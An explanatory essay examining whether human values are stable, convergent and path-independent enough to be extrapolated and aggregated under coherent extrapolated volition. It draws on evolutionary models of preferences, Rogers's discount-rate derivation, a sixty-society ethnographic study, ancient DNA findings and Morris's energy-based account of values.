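# Whether Human Values Are Stable Enough to Extrapolate and Aggregate

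## What it means to extrapolate and aggregate human values

Human values are the things people care about and use to judge outcomes or conduct, such as honesty, the welfare of their children or a quiet life. Some theories in ethics hold that the right thing to do depends on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than on what they want now. A few proposals for guiding very powerful AI systems apply this idea. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under CEV, a powerful AI would act on the wishes that humanity would share after idealised growth and reflection.

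This kind of procedure works only if what a person would want on reflection eventually settles. Suppose a woman's answer changes between one year of reflection and two, and again by ten, with no sign that the changes are getting smaller. Then there is no definite answer to what she would want on reflection. Whoever runs the procedure has to choose when to stop, and that choice determines the answer. A similar difficulty arises if two people who reflect equally well end up disagreeing more than they did at the start. How serious these difficulties are depends a good deal on where human values come from.

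### Preferences, values and the two operations

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks rain is, and also on how much she cares about staying dry and about walking unencumbered. These more lasting concerns are her values, and they can stay the same even if a new forecast flips her preference.

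An instrumental value is something a person values only for what it brings, such as money. A basic value is something she cares about for its own sake, as people often do a friend's company. Instrumental values respond to information fairly predictably. Someone who takes a vitamin pill for her health will lose interest in the pill once she learns that it does nothing, but she will care about her health as much as before. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that human values have a rational structure that would let an AI infer some of them from others, as well as from behaviour. If this is right, a good part of extrapolation may look like ordinary reasoning from ends to means. Basic values are harder to extrapolate because it isn't obvious what fact could show a person that she is wrong to care about friendship. If long reflection does change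 such a value, the change comes from something other than correcting a factual mistake.

Extrapolation means working out what someone would value after specified changes, such as more knowledge or more time to think. People do this in small ways all the time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find lemonade but no orange juice. You guess that she would ask for lemonade if she knew this, so you bring her that.

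Aggregation means combining the values of many people into one verdict. If two friends want juice and you can carry only one kind, Arbital suggests looking for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you flip a coin to decide which friend to favor, then pick a juice that friend likes and the other doesn't much mind. A single person's preferences can also be hard to combine. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings fits all of those choices. You could make her choose among all three at once, work out which she would enjoy most, or ask what she would say after learning that her preferences run in a circle, but these methods may give different answers.

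Aggregation can also involve one person's values at different times. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate may expect the decision to change what she cares about, and so must ask whether her present or later values should count.

A little notation helps to keep the two operations apart. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, define a person's will as their considered preferences across all possible futures. They write the will of humanity at time *t* as the set

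*w*ₜ = {*w*ₜ¹, …, *w*ₜᴺ},

with one entry for each of the *N* people alive. Extrapolation replaces each entry with an idealised one. Aggregation is a function that takes the whole set and returns a single decision. Konya and colleagues point out that no decision follows from the set without such a function, and they decline to say which function is right. The subscript *t* is easy to overlook. If people's entries in twenty years will differ from their entries today, the same function applied to the same people can return a different decision.

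### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is box B, because he wanted the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

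CEV extends this idea from one man and one fact to all people and everything they might learn. Yudkowsky describes it, "in poetic terms", as what we would wish under a series of conditions.

"Knew more" is the diamond case. Fred with the right information asks for box B.

"Thought faster" covers mistakes of reasoning. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week of thought. He stretches the phrase to include thinking better.

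"Were more the people we wished we were" is a bigger step, because it changes motives as well as beliefs. Fred now decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The example is easy because Fred's own moral beliefs already condemn the killing. It gives less guidance about a person who is content with his hatreds.

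The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell, because people form their views by living and arguing with one another. He also hoped that some of these social forces make people kinder. He granted that predicting social interaction is probably intractable, but he thought it no more intractable than predicting one individual.

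The remaining conditions limit what an AI may do with the result. It acts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and waits where humanity's course is still unpredictable. It acts "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", under rules for weighing agreement against disagreement that involve more than counting how many people agree. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the procedure counts only the desires a person would want counted. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people turn out to want that. Yudkowsky therefore thought of CEV as a starting point for finding out which arrangement humanity would choose, which might be something other than CEV.

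None of this is an algorithm. Yudkowsky calls the step from reading Fred's mind to stating Fred's volition "something complicated", but he names three quantities for describing how badly an extrapolation might turn out.

Spread means unpredictability. If the best available forecast gives a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out. Spread can be large for individuals but small for a population. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which we can't predict much about any one person but can be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposition.

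Muddle is self-contradiction. You are muddled about the banana if you would complain about not getting it but wouldn't want it once you had it. Fred is muddled about the boxes if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in B but would be indignant to find A empty.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the answer would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible rather than annoying or outrageous. Yudkowsky puts the decision to spare Steve at medium distance.

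Extrapolating further usually adds distance, but it can reduce spread. For example, a man who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if he were a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. Extrapolation can also increase spread, as when someone is unsure what kind of person to become and hundreds of later choices depend on the answer. So there is no general reason to expect more idealisation to give a clearer answer.

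Yudkowsky called the three quantities "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with something more principled. He had predicted that the essay would be out of date by late June 2004, and he added a note that it took two days. His mistake was conflating CEV as a first step, meant to find out what people want, with CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", an arrangement that people might live under for a time while they grew up. He now thought that his rules about agreement belonged mainly with the second. He wrote that he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005.

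Yudkowsky kept the core idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) mentions the early verdict that it was obsolete and argues for a replacement, but that verdict is weak evidence against the core idea, since Yudkowsky's note adds that the text "isn't too far from the mark". Arbital still presents CEV as the ideal target for a superintelligence, although not for anybody's first attempt at building one. Its short summary lists more knowledge, faster thought, and better self-knowledge and self-control, but not growing up together. The term is also used outside AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long debated the proposal, notes that writers often use "CEV" simply for what an idealised version of a person would want.

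People's extrapolated wishes may not cohere. The same LessWrong entry quotes Yudkowsky explaining that the word "coherent" restricts the AI to the parts that do, without guaranteeing that they will. In 2004 he accepted that enough spread would rule out CEV as a solution, and that there might be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. Arbital is less ready to accept that conclusion. It argues that if people agree that they don't want an AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and leave the toppings alone. If nothing coheres anywhere, it says, the designers have probably chosen a silly method of extrapolation and should reconsider it.

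This view has some merit, because it would be strange if we could not say what it means to help a large group of people, some of whom are starving. But it also means treating a failure to find agreement as a fault in the method before questioning whether agreement exists. Designers who revise the method until it finds agreement may be producing that agreement themselves. Arbital acknowledges part of this danger, warning that a project that needed a dozen tries would have something very wrong with it.

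### Stability, convergence and path independence

People who ask whether human values are "stable enough" for CEV or something like it may mean any of three things. Values are stable, strictly speaking, if they stay the same over time or return to where they were after a disturbance. They converge if the values of different people or societies become more alike. They are path-independent if they end up in the same place regardless of the order of the steps and any accidents along the way, and path-dependent if they don't.

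Values can be stable even when they depend on chance and don't converge across people. Suppose two sisters, Ana and Bea, each pick up their attitude to money from their first employer and keep it for life. Ana happened to work for a miser and is thrifty, while Bea worked for a generous man and is open-handed. When Ana receives a windfall, she goes on a month-long spree and then returns to saving. Both sisters' values are stable, but they don't become more alike, and each sister would have had the other's values if they had swapped first jobs.

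Now suppose that they share a house and copy each other. Within a few years they handle money in much the same way, so they have converged. But their shared attitude keeps changing with the neighbours they happen to meet, and it would have been different if they had met other neighbours.

Values can be path independent without being stable or converging. Suppose two sisters' attitudes to money depend only on temperament and age. Ana gets thriftier every decade and Bea gets more generous, whatever happens to either of them. Anyone who knew their temperaments could predict their attitudes at sixty, even though those attitudes keep changing and growing more different.

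Extrapolating one person's values requires them to be stable, since otherwise the result depends on when the extrapolation stops. It also requires path independence, or at least some reason to prefer one order of learning and experience over another. Aggregating different people's values is easier if the values converge, but it is still possible without convergence if people accept some rule for combining values that differ.

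Stability is only one of the properties that extrapolating values requires, though it is the one most easily mistaken for all of them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares civilisation to a ball rolling over a varied landscape, which changes speed and direction many times but eventually comes to rest in a valley. It uses the comparison to argue that past upheaval in values doesn't show that upheaval will continue, which seems right. But a landscape can have many valleys, and the fact that the ball has come to rest in one doesn't show whether a slightly different push would have left it in another. If the valley's sides are steep, the values are locked in, meaning that they have become very hard to change, whether or not anybody had good reason to choose them.

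Yudkowsky accepted that extrapolation might be path-dependent. In his essay, a hunter-gatherer named Fred would need years of education before he could say how an AI ought to work, and Yudkowsky remarks that different possible histories of Fred would probably produce different AIs. Similarly, he says that different reasonable starting definitions of CEV might lead to one end point, or to several that are each satisfactory by their own standard. He was willing to accept several as long as life there was good. This tolerance requires a judgement about which end points are good enough, and people at different end points may not agree on it.

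### Two accounts of where values come from

On the adaptationist account, values are what genetic or cultural selection favoured in given circumstances. The philosopher Sharon Street, whose main concern is whether moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, takes it as scientific fact that Darwinian forces have deeply influenced the content of human values. Selection can bring a population to an evolutionary equilibrium, a state in which no available variant does better, and values at that equilibrium should remain stable as long as the circumstances do. Dearnaley wants to define "human values" using evolutionary psychology instead of CEV, partly because nobody knows whether CEV's extrapolation converges, or converges to only one result. He acknowledges that his own proposal leaves many questions unanswered. Evolved moral intuitions give clear answers to some questions (they favour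 fairness and oppose killing everyone) but little or no answer on matters far from the conditions in which they evolved. In his terms, they supply only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes, which is compatible with a great many complete rankings. Values could therefore be perfectly stable and still not determine what to do.

On the feedback-loop account, values shape technology and institutions, which in turn reshape values, with no guarantee that they ever settle. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* holds that values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence which changes happen. Accidents can also matter a great deal. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that the theory of cultural evolution explains why many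 moral changes are contingent, meaning they could have gone otherwise. If this account is right, anyone extrapolating from today's values is predicting a process that their own technology may be altering.

Both accounts can be partly true. Selection may have fixed some broad dispositions, such as concern for one's children, while circumstances determine how people express them. Biologists would call such a disposition a conditional adaptation, because it produces different values in different conditions. So someone can accept the adaptationist account and still expect values to keep changing for as long as people keep changing the conditions they live in. The remaining dispute is over how much of what people care about is fixed, and whether those conditions will ever stop changing.

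## How natural selection could have fixed human preferences

Natural selection can shape a preference the way it shapes a leg or a liver. In a hypothetical band of foragers, people differ in how far they will walk for fruit. Some won't go more than a kilometre and often go hungry, while others will walk fifteen, and leopards sometimes attack them. Children take after their parents in this, partly because of their genes. People who will walk about six kilometres raise the most surviving children, so their share of the band grows a little in every generation until nearly everyone has a similar range. New mutations still make a few people willing to walk less or more than that, but their descendants do slightly worse than everyone else's, and the mutations die out.

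The band's preference is now in evolutionary equilibrium, since no available variant does better. To reach that point, people's preferences had to differ in ways that were partly heritable and that affected how many of their children survived. If people had simply picked up their walking habits from whichever friends they went out with, selection on genes could not have shaped those habits.

A preference like this is stable in the strict sense. If a flood happens to kill most of the less adventurous walkers, the average range rises, and selection brings it back down over the following generations. But the six-kilometre optimum depends on the leopards. If they disappear, the best range might be nine kilometres, and the band will be out of equilibrium even though nobody's preference has changed yet.

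Selection may also have more than one equilibrium, because the best choice sometimes depends on what everyone else does. Suppose two people reach the same fruit tree. If the rest of the band always yields to whoever arrived first, a latecomer who insists on the fruit gets into fights that others avoid. If the rest of the band yields to the older person, a young woman who got there first and stands her ground has the same trouble. Once either rule is common, selection can keep alternatives from spreading. An evolved preference can therefore be stable but path-dependent, since the rule a band follows may depend on an accident many generations ago.

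### Why people want food and status rather than descendants

Most people don't want as many descendants as possible, even though natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain this by distinguishing information that can be built into inherited desires from information that people gather for themselves. Food was good for people's ancestors over a very long history, so selection could build in a desire for it. Where the figs are this year can't be built into a desire, but a woman can find that out for herself. If she wants food and uses her own knowledge to get it, she can make the choice that is best for her reproduction without ever thinking about reproduction. If she wanted only descendants, she would have to work out from scratch whether figs, sleep or a good reputation would bring her more grandchildren,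 and one lifetime would give her very little evidence about that.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown odds, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Individuals whose utility comes from the rate at which they produce expected offspring can adapt quickly to whatever the odds turn out to be, using only a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* suggest that people may have simpler utility functions than reproductive success itself because they couldn't do the necessary calculations in time.

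Natural selection could have fixed preferences for status and fairness in a similar way. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) points out that many animals settle disputes by displaying their strength and deferring to the stronger party, which often produces a hierarchy where rank decides who gets what. In such a group, wanting rank is a good substitute for wanting everything rank brings. When two rivals are equally strong, an even split spares them both a fight, so a preference for even splits can be an advantage.

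These models describe what could have happened, and not everyone accepts them. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson ignores useful distinctions from other evolutionary work, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

If the general idea is right, though, it matters for extrapolation. The desires that selection built in are basic values. Suppose a woman learns that friendship helped her ancestors to raise children. She has not learned that friendship is a means to something she wants more, since she never had the goal of maximising her descendants. So the discovery doesn't by itself give her a reason to care less about her friends. (Some philosophers think that evolutionary explanations should make her doubt her moral beliefs, which is a separate argument.)

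### Deriving a discount rate

Impatience is one of the few preferences whose evolutionary equilibrium researchers have tried to calculate. Economists measure it with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value because it comes later. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994) assumed that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium and asked what they would have to be.

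He starts with an allele, a variant of a gene, that makes a mother give something up now so that a relative will gain later. It lowers her chance of survival by a small amount *c*, and τ years later it raises the relative's chance by *b*. Rogers weights each change by the person's reproductive value *v*, which is roughly the number of children she can still expect to have. He multiplies the relative's gain by their relatedness *r*, the chance that the relative carries the same rare allele. If the population grows at a rate ρ, later births also count for less, since each is a smaller share of the total. The allele neither spreads nor declines when

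*v*(mother) × *c* = *r* × e^(−ρτ) × *v*(relative) × *b*.

Now suppose that the relative is a daughter, and that she will benefit when she reaches the age her mother is now. The delay is then one generation, *T*. Mother and daughter have the same reproductive value at the same age, so the two *v* terms cancel. Their relatedness is one half, which leaves

*b*/*c* = 2e^(ρ*T*).

With no population growth, the daughter's gain has to be twice the mother's loss, because the daughter has only a 50% chance of carrying the allele.

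To get from survival to money, Rogers assumes that mother and daughter are equally wealthy at that age. If the mother can save at an interest rate *i*, one unit grows to e^(*iT*) over the generation. When the market and selection are both in equilibrium, the two ratios must match. So e^(*iT*) = 2e^(ρ*T*), and therefore

*i* = (ln 2)/*T* + ρ.

Before the last few centuries, the human population grew so slowly that ρ was close to zero. With a generation of 28 years, the rate is 0.693/28, or about 2.5% a year. Rogers used a generation of 28.9 years, from Taiwan in 1906, and got 2.4%, which he thought agreed reasonably well with real long-term interest rates.

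A fuller version of Rogers's model, in which the mother doesn't know which relative will benefit, predicts that impatience varies with age. A woman of 20 should value a survival benefit that arrives when she is 40 about half as much as the same benefit now, with most of the discounting in the first ten years. Young adults should be more impatient than their elders, and Rogers cites their high crime rates as support. He also expects the long-term discount rate to stay near 2% regardless of current population growth, because preferences that change only through genetic evolution change too slowly to respond to a baby boom. If he were right, this would be a very stable human preference with a known value.

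Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also called *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, point out a flaw in the derivation. The equation holds only if mothers save for daughters in this way and are indifferent about saving slightly more. In their small model, nobody lives past the age of three. Parents give resources to their young children, but in equilibrium nobody makes the same-age transfer that Rogers relied on.

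Suppose that savings grow by a factor of 1.8 over a generation and the population is constant. A unit that a mother saves becomes 1.8 units for her daughter. Since the daughter counts half, that is worth 0.9 by the mother's evolved standard, compared with 1 if she uses the unit herself. So she saves nothing, and she would also save nothing if the factor were 1.5 or 1.2. The market need not raise the factor to 2, because transfers to children at other ages can set the interest rate.

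Many same-age transfers are also possible. A mother of 20 could save for her newborn daughter to use in 20 years, and a mother of 30 could do the same over 30 years. The first mother would be indifferent if her savings doubled in 20 years, and the second if hers doubled in 30. Those doubling times require interest rates of about 3.5% and 2.3%, so no single market rate could make both mothers indifferent.

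Robson and Szentes find a second fault in Rogers's measure of reproductive value. It treats all children alike, but a child who gets resources from her parents is more likely to survive than a sister who gets none. In their model, using his measure makes parents save too little. He also leaves out the chance that the recipient dies before the benefit arrives. Robson and Szentes keep his basic approach and agree that the one-half relatedness between mother and daughter matters, but they conclude that the 2% figure doesn't generally follow.

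Later models add mortality back. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that when each person's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate. Disasters that change survival rates for everyone at once push the discount rate higher. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, use a corrected notion of reproductive value and find that the young may well be "too impatient" and the old "too patient", which is close to what Rogers expected of adults. But *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that impatience is probably U-shaped across age, whereas Rogers expected it to be low in childhood and highest in early adulthood.

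Selection may well explain why people are impatient at all, but we can't yet work out from the assumption of equilibrium how impatient they should be, and there may not even be a single answer for each person. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) offers an evolutionary explanation for why people's short-run and long-run interests conflict. If a man sincerely plans to save and then sincerely prefers to spend, both preferences may be products of selection, and anyone extrapolating his values has to decide which to use.

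### Approval of cooperation in sixty societies

Researchers can look for values that turn up everywhere instead of deriving a preference from theory. Curry and colleagues regard morality as a set of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation that people keep facing. They identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Their theory predicts that people will consider all seven morally good wherever they arise.

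They tested this on a large archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of the societies they study. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from six world regions, chosen partly to reduce the effect of neighbouring societies copying each other. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one professional ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They searched for passages about ethics, norms and related subjects, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

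Two of the authors read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes matched on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, which Curry and colleagues call moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Agreement was poor on dividing disputed resources, because the third coder had also counted ordinary sharing. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

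Of the 962 observations of moral approval or disapproval, 961 were approving. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people. One ethnographer reported that they admired stealing openly from others because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

This is good evidence against the idea that societies differ without limit in what they call good. The coding was generous, since a passing mention of "property rights" was enough to count as approval, but the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph was evidence at all, never about whether it was for or against a behaviour. The study is weaker evidence that every society has all seven values. The records showed an average of 4.4 of the seven per society, and it is hard to know whether the others were absent or just unrecorded. The result also doesn't show that the values are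 genetic. The theory explicitly includes cultural inventions, and people who face the same problem may invent the same solution.

The bigger gap for aggregation is that the coders recorded whether people approved of a behaviour but not how much it mattered to them. Two societies may both approve of helping family and of dividing things fairly, yet disagree about whether an official should give a job to her brother or to a better-qualified stranger. Curry and colleagues list 18 further examples from the ethnographies in which two of the seven values conflicted, nine of them between helping family and helping one's group. They suggest that people condemn cooperation only when it comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation. This may be right, but in the official's case it isn't obvious whether a loyal family or a well-run office is the larger form.

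People can also share a value and fight because of it. One of the study's examples of helping one's group is going to war to defend it. If two neighbouring peoples both prize loyalty to their own side, a survey will show that they agree, but a procedure for aggregating their values will have trouble satisfying both.

### Recent selection and evolved desires in modern settings

Researchers can use ancient DNA to check part of the claim about equilibrium. If human genes had reached an equilibrium long ago, useful variants should no longer be spreading. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) looked for such variants in 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East who lived over the past 18,000 years. An earlier version, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues,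 2024), covered 8,433 ancient people.

A variant can also become more common because people who carry it moved in. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether the date when people lived helps to predict each variant's frequency after accounting for their ancestry. The genetic predictor of height seemed to change dramatically over time, but the change disappeared after they made this correction.

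An ancient DNA study found 479 places in the genome where the estimated probability of directional selection, meaning a sustained push in one direction, was above 99%. No earlier study using ancient DNA had found more than 21. Sometimes the direction reversed. One variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies increased in frequency from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become common.

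So we can't safely assume that human genes in general have been at equilibrium since the Stone Age. But the evidence is much weaker for behaviour. The selected variants accounted for 3 to 8 times the baseline share of inherited differences in blood, immune and inflammatory traits. For behavioural traits the range was 0.99 to 1.46 times the baseline, which is compatible with no excess, and for psychiatric traits it was 0.90 to 1.08.

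Akbari and colleagues did find changes with a different test, which added together many variants with small effects to make scores that predict traits in people today. Over ten thousand years, the score for schizophrenia fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and scores for measures of cognitive performance rose. But researchers estimated the variants' effects in industrialised societies, and Akbari and colleagues warn against reading the results as selection on the traits themselves. A variant that predicts schizophrenia in a modern city may have spread or declined among early farmers for a different reason. Even a real change in the risk of schizophrenia would be very different from a change in what people care about.

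The lack of a clear behavioural signal doesn't establish equilibrium either. It could mean that selection is holding people's values in place, that selection on them is too weak to detect, or that the relevant genes have little to do with the traits geneticists have measured. The data also come from one part of the world.

The speed of change may be more useful here than its direction. Akbari and colleagues found a typical selective advantage of a little under 1% at the places in the genome they identified outside one group of immune genes. With that advantage in every generation, a variant would take about 250 generations, or some 7,000 years, to go from a tenth of the population's gene copies to half. Selection of this strength has had enough time to respond to farming, but not to cheap sugar, which has been available for only a few centuries.

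Evolutionary psychologists call a desire a mismatch when it suited an earlier environment better than the present one. The usual example is a taste for sweet and fatty food. A forager probably benefited from eating all the honey she could find, but her descendant with a supermarket nearby may develop diabetes. Selection may have been correcting a related mismatch, since Akbari and colleagues found that genetic variants that now raise body fat have become less common over the past ten thousand years. This fits the "thrifty genes" hypothesis, which holds that storing fat helped hunter-gatherers survive scarcity but became harmful once people produced their own food. However, early farmers' skeletons show signs of poor nutrition, which doesn't fit the hypothesis as well.

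Evolutionary mismatch complicates the adaptationist case for stability. The taste for sugar is stable in the sense that it has lasted, but it has lasted because selection is slow, not because it is still the best taste to have. If a drug or a genetic treatment removed it, there is no particular reason to think selection would bring it back. Anyone who treats evolved desires as a fixed base for extrapolation is relying partly on selection being slow to change them.

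### Dearnaley's proposal

In his replacement for CEV, Dearnaley defines human values as people's evolved adaptations concerning which outcomes they prefer. Some of these serve the reproductive interests of a person and her kin, and he includes among them a desire for all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as the sense that almost all of that money belongs to someone else. An AI trying to learn human values would study both.

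This approach is attractive because it gives the AI a factual question to investigate and a theory that predicts where people's desires will misfire. It also doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle what is truly good. Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology is immature and that much of it consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. The trouble over the discount rate suggests he is right to be cautious. He claims only to have defined the target and found a field in which to start looking for it.

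Evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, so they leave some pairs unranked. If people's intuitions put both a society that stresses individual rights and a society that stresses group unity above human extinction, but don't rank the two societies against each other, then two complete rankings are compatible with the intuitions, one with each society on top. If the intuitions leave ten kinds of society unranked among themselves, there are 3,628,800 ways to put them in order. Dearnaley would accept any AI whose goals fit the partial ordering, and he describes what remains as "a lot of good design choices". But somebody still has to choose among those designs, and the people who live under one may care very much which one it is.

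He argues that everyone's values should count roughly equally, because under our evolved sense of fairness every member of the group counts roughly equally, and global trade has made all of humanity one group. But the 60-society study found that people also approve of favouring their own families and groups, and the case that those intuitions evolved is as good as the case for fairness. Putting fairness first requires ranking the intuitions themselves, and a partial ordering may not contain that ranking.

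Dearnaley has more trouble with evolutionary mismatch. If an AI finds that people love sugar and that it is killing them, it could respect either their love of sugar or the values they would have if they were perfectly evolved for supermarkets. Dearnaley says that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle which, because it predicts best at equilibrium and modern life is far from equilibrium. He falls back on something like CEV, in which the AI discusses with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and so on, and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. His replacement for CEV therefore needs CEV in just the cases where people's present desires are a poor guide. The added condition is also strange, because people better adapted to modern life might care less about something we now treasure, and it isn't clear why their view should bind us.

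Some of the sharpest objections in the comments on Dearnaley's post concern his claims about AI systems. He argues that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, which have interests of their own and can become allies. Since people can build an AI to want only what is good for them, he thinks that giving it moral weight is a category error, and a potentially fatal one with very capable systems. One commenter replies that most people have no say in how these systems are built, so a strategy that makes sense for the builders may not make sense for everyone else. The commenter adds that behaviour can fall short of the evolutionary optimum without being a bad way to act.

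The commenter's more fundamental objection rests on a moral intuition that a sentient being's suffering matters unconditionally. He or she wouldn't want to switch this intuition off even if it were an evolutionary mistake. The commenter also denies that humans must ignore the suffering of machines to survive. People could give such systems a right to be stored safely until society is able to look after them properly.

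Dearnaley presents his view as practical advice and says that he isn't deriving moral duties from biology. Even so, the exchange exposes a problem with using evolution to decide which human preferences are mistakes. On the evolutionary account, the craving for sugar is a mistake, and the man who loves cake agrees on reflection, since he doesn't want to die of diabetes. But the commenter has heard the evolutionary explanation of the intuition about suffering, thought about it and kept the intuition. If human values are whatever evolution put there, then this concern for suffering is one of them, and Dearnaley can call it a mistake only by using a standard that the commenter doesn't accept.

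## How cultures adapt their values to their circumstances

Genes change too slowly to explain why a woman in Birmingham and her great-great-grandmother disagree about whether a wife should obey her husband. An adaptationist can still explain it, because people also inherit habits by copying their parents, their neighbours and anyone who seems to be doing well, and habits that work tend to get copied more. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes the view of its researchers Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster.

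Suppose a people splits into two villages. One moves to the coast and fishes from boats that need ten rowers, while the other keeps goats in the hills, each family on its own. On the coast, a man who keeps the whole catch can't find a crew next season, so he learns to share. His nephew copies him and shares from the start. If another coastal village never learns to share, it can't crew its boats, and its people gradually leave for villages that do. After a few generations, the coastal people think stinginess is about the worst fault a person can have. The hill people don't much mind it, but they despise a man who lets somebody steal his goats.

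Nobody planned either morality. The process needs only some variety, part of which comes from mistakes. Mesoudi (2017) compares errors of perception, which leave a learner with a slightly different habit from the one she meant to copy, to random genetic mutations. Whom people copy also matters. UC Merced's *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) summarises a model by Paul Smaldino in which people prefer to copy whichever group knows more about local conditions. For example, a hill family that moved to the coast would do well to copy the fishermen.

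On this account, values change whenever people's circumstances do, but the rule that leads from circumstances to values may be stable. If hill families who moved to the coast came to prize sharing, and coastal families who moved to the hills stopped prizing it, that would be good evidence that both had been following the same rule. Some animals' bodies follow rules like this. Certain water fleas grow a protective helmet only when the water carries chemical traces of predators. It makes no sense to ask whether such a flea is "really" a helmeted animal without saying what water it grew up in. Anyone extrapolating human values may have the same difficulty, because she has to say what circumstances she is imagining people in, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

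### Morris on energy and values

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris proposes an unusually bold rule of this kind in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). The book begins with a dig in the Greek village of Assiros in 1982, where an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When one of the students asked why she wasn't riding, the man said that she didn't have a donkey. Morris wants a theory that explains both this answer and why it shocked a student from Birmingham.

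Morris's theory is that how people get energy determines how they organise their society, and each kind of organisation rewards particular values. Foragers get their energy from wild plants and animals, farmers get it from domesticated ones, and fossil-fuel users add coal, gas and oil. Morris notes in *Prosperity in the very long run* that a person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day to live, and that people who get more can turn the surplus into whatever makes them feel prosperous, from hospitals to stocks and bonds.

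Morris finds three broad systems of values over the last 20,000 years, those of foragers, farmers and fossil-fuel users. Foragers mostly want people to be equals and dislike being ranked, but they accept a good deal of violence. Farmers, who for him include nearly everybody in the ten thousand years before 1800, value hierarchy over equality and tolerate less violence. Fossil-fuel users value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that tolerance of violence falls at each step, while tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then falls again. The theory therefore describes more than steady moral improvement.

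Values adapt through selection among communities. On this account, a farming society in which people obeyed their landlords and kings could grow more grain and fight off more raiders than one in which everybody argued as an equal. Communities whose values suited their way of life outlasted others, and the survivors thought their own values were simply right. *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017), a review of Morris's book, quotes his slogan for the result, "each age gets the thought it needs".

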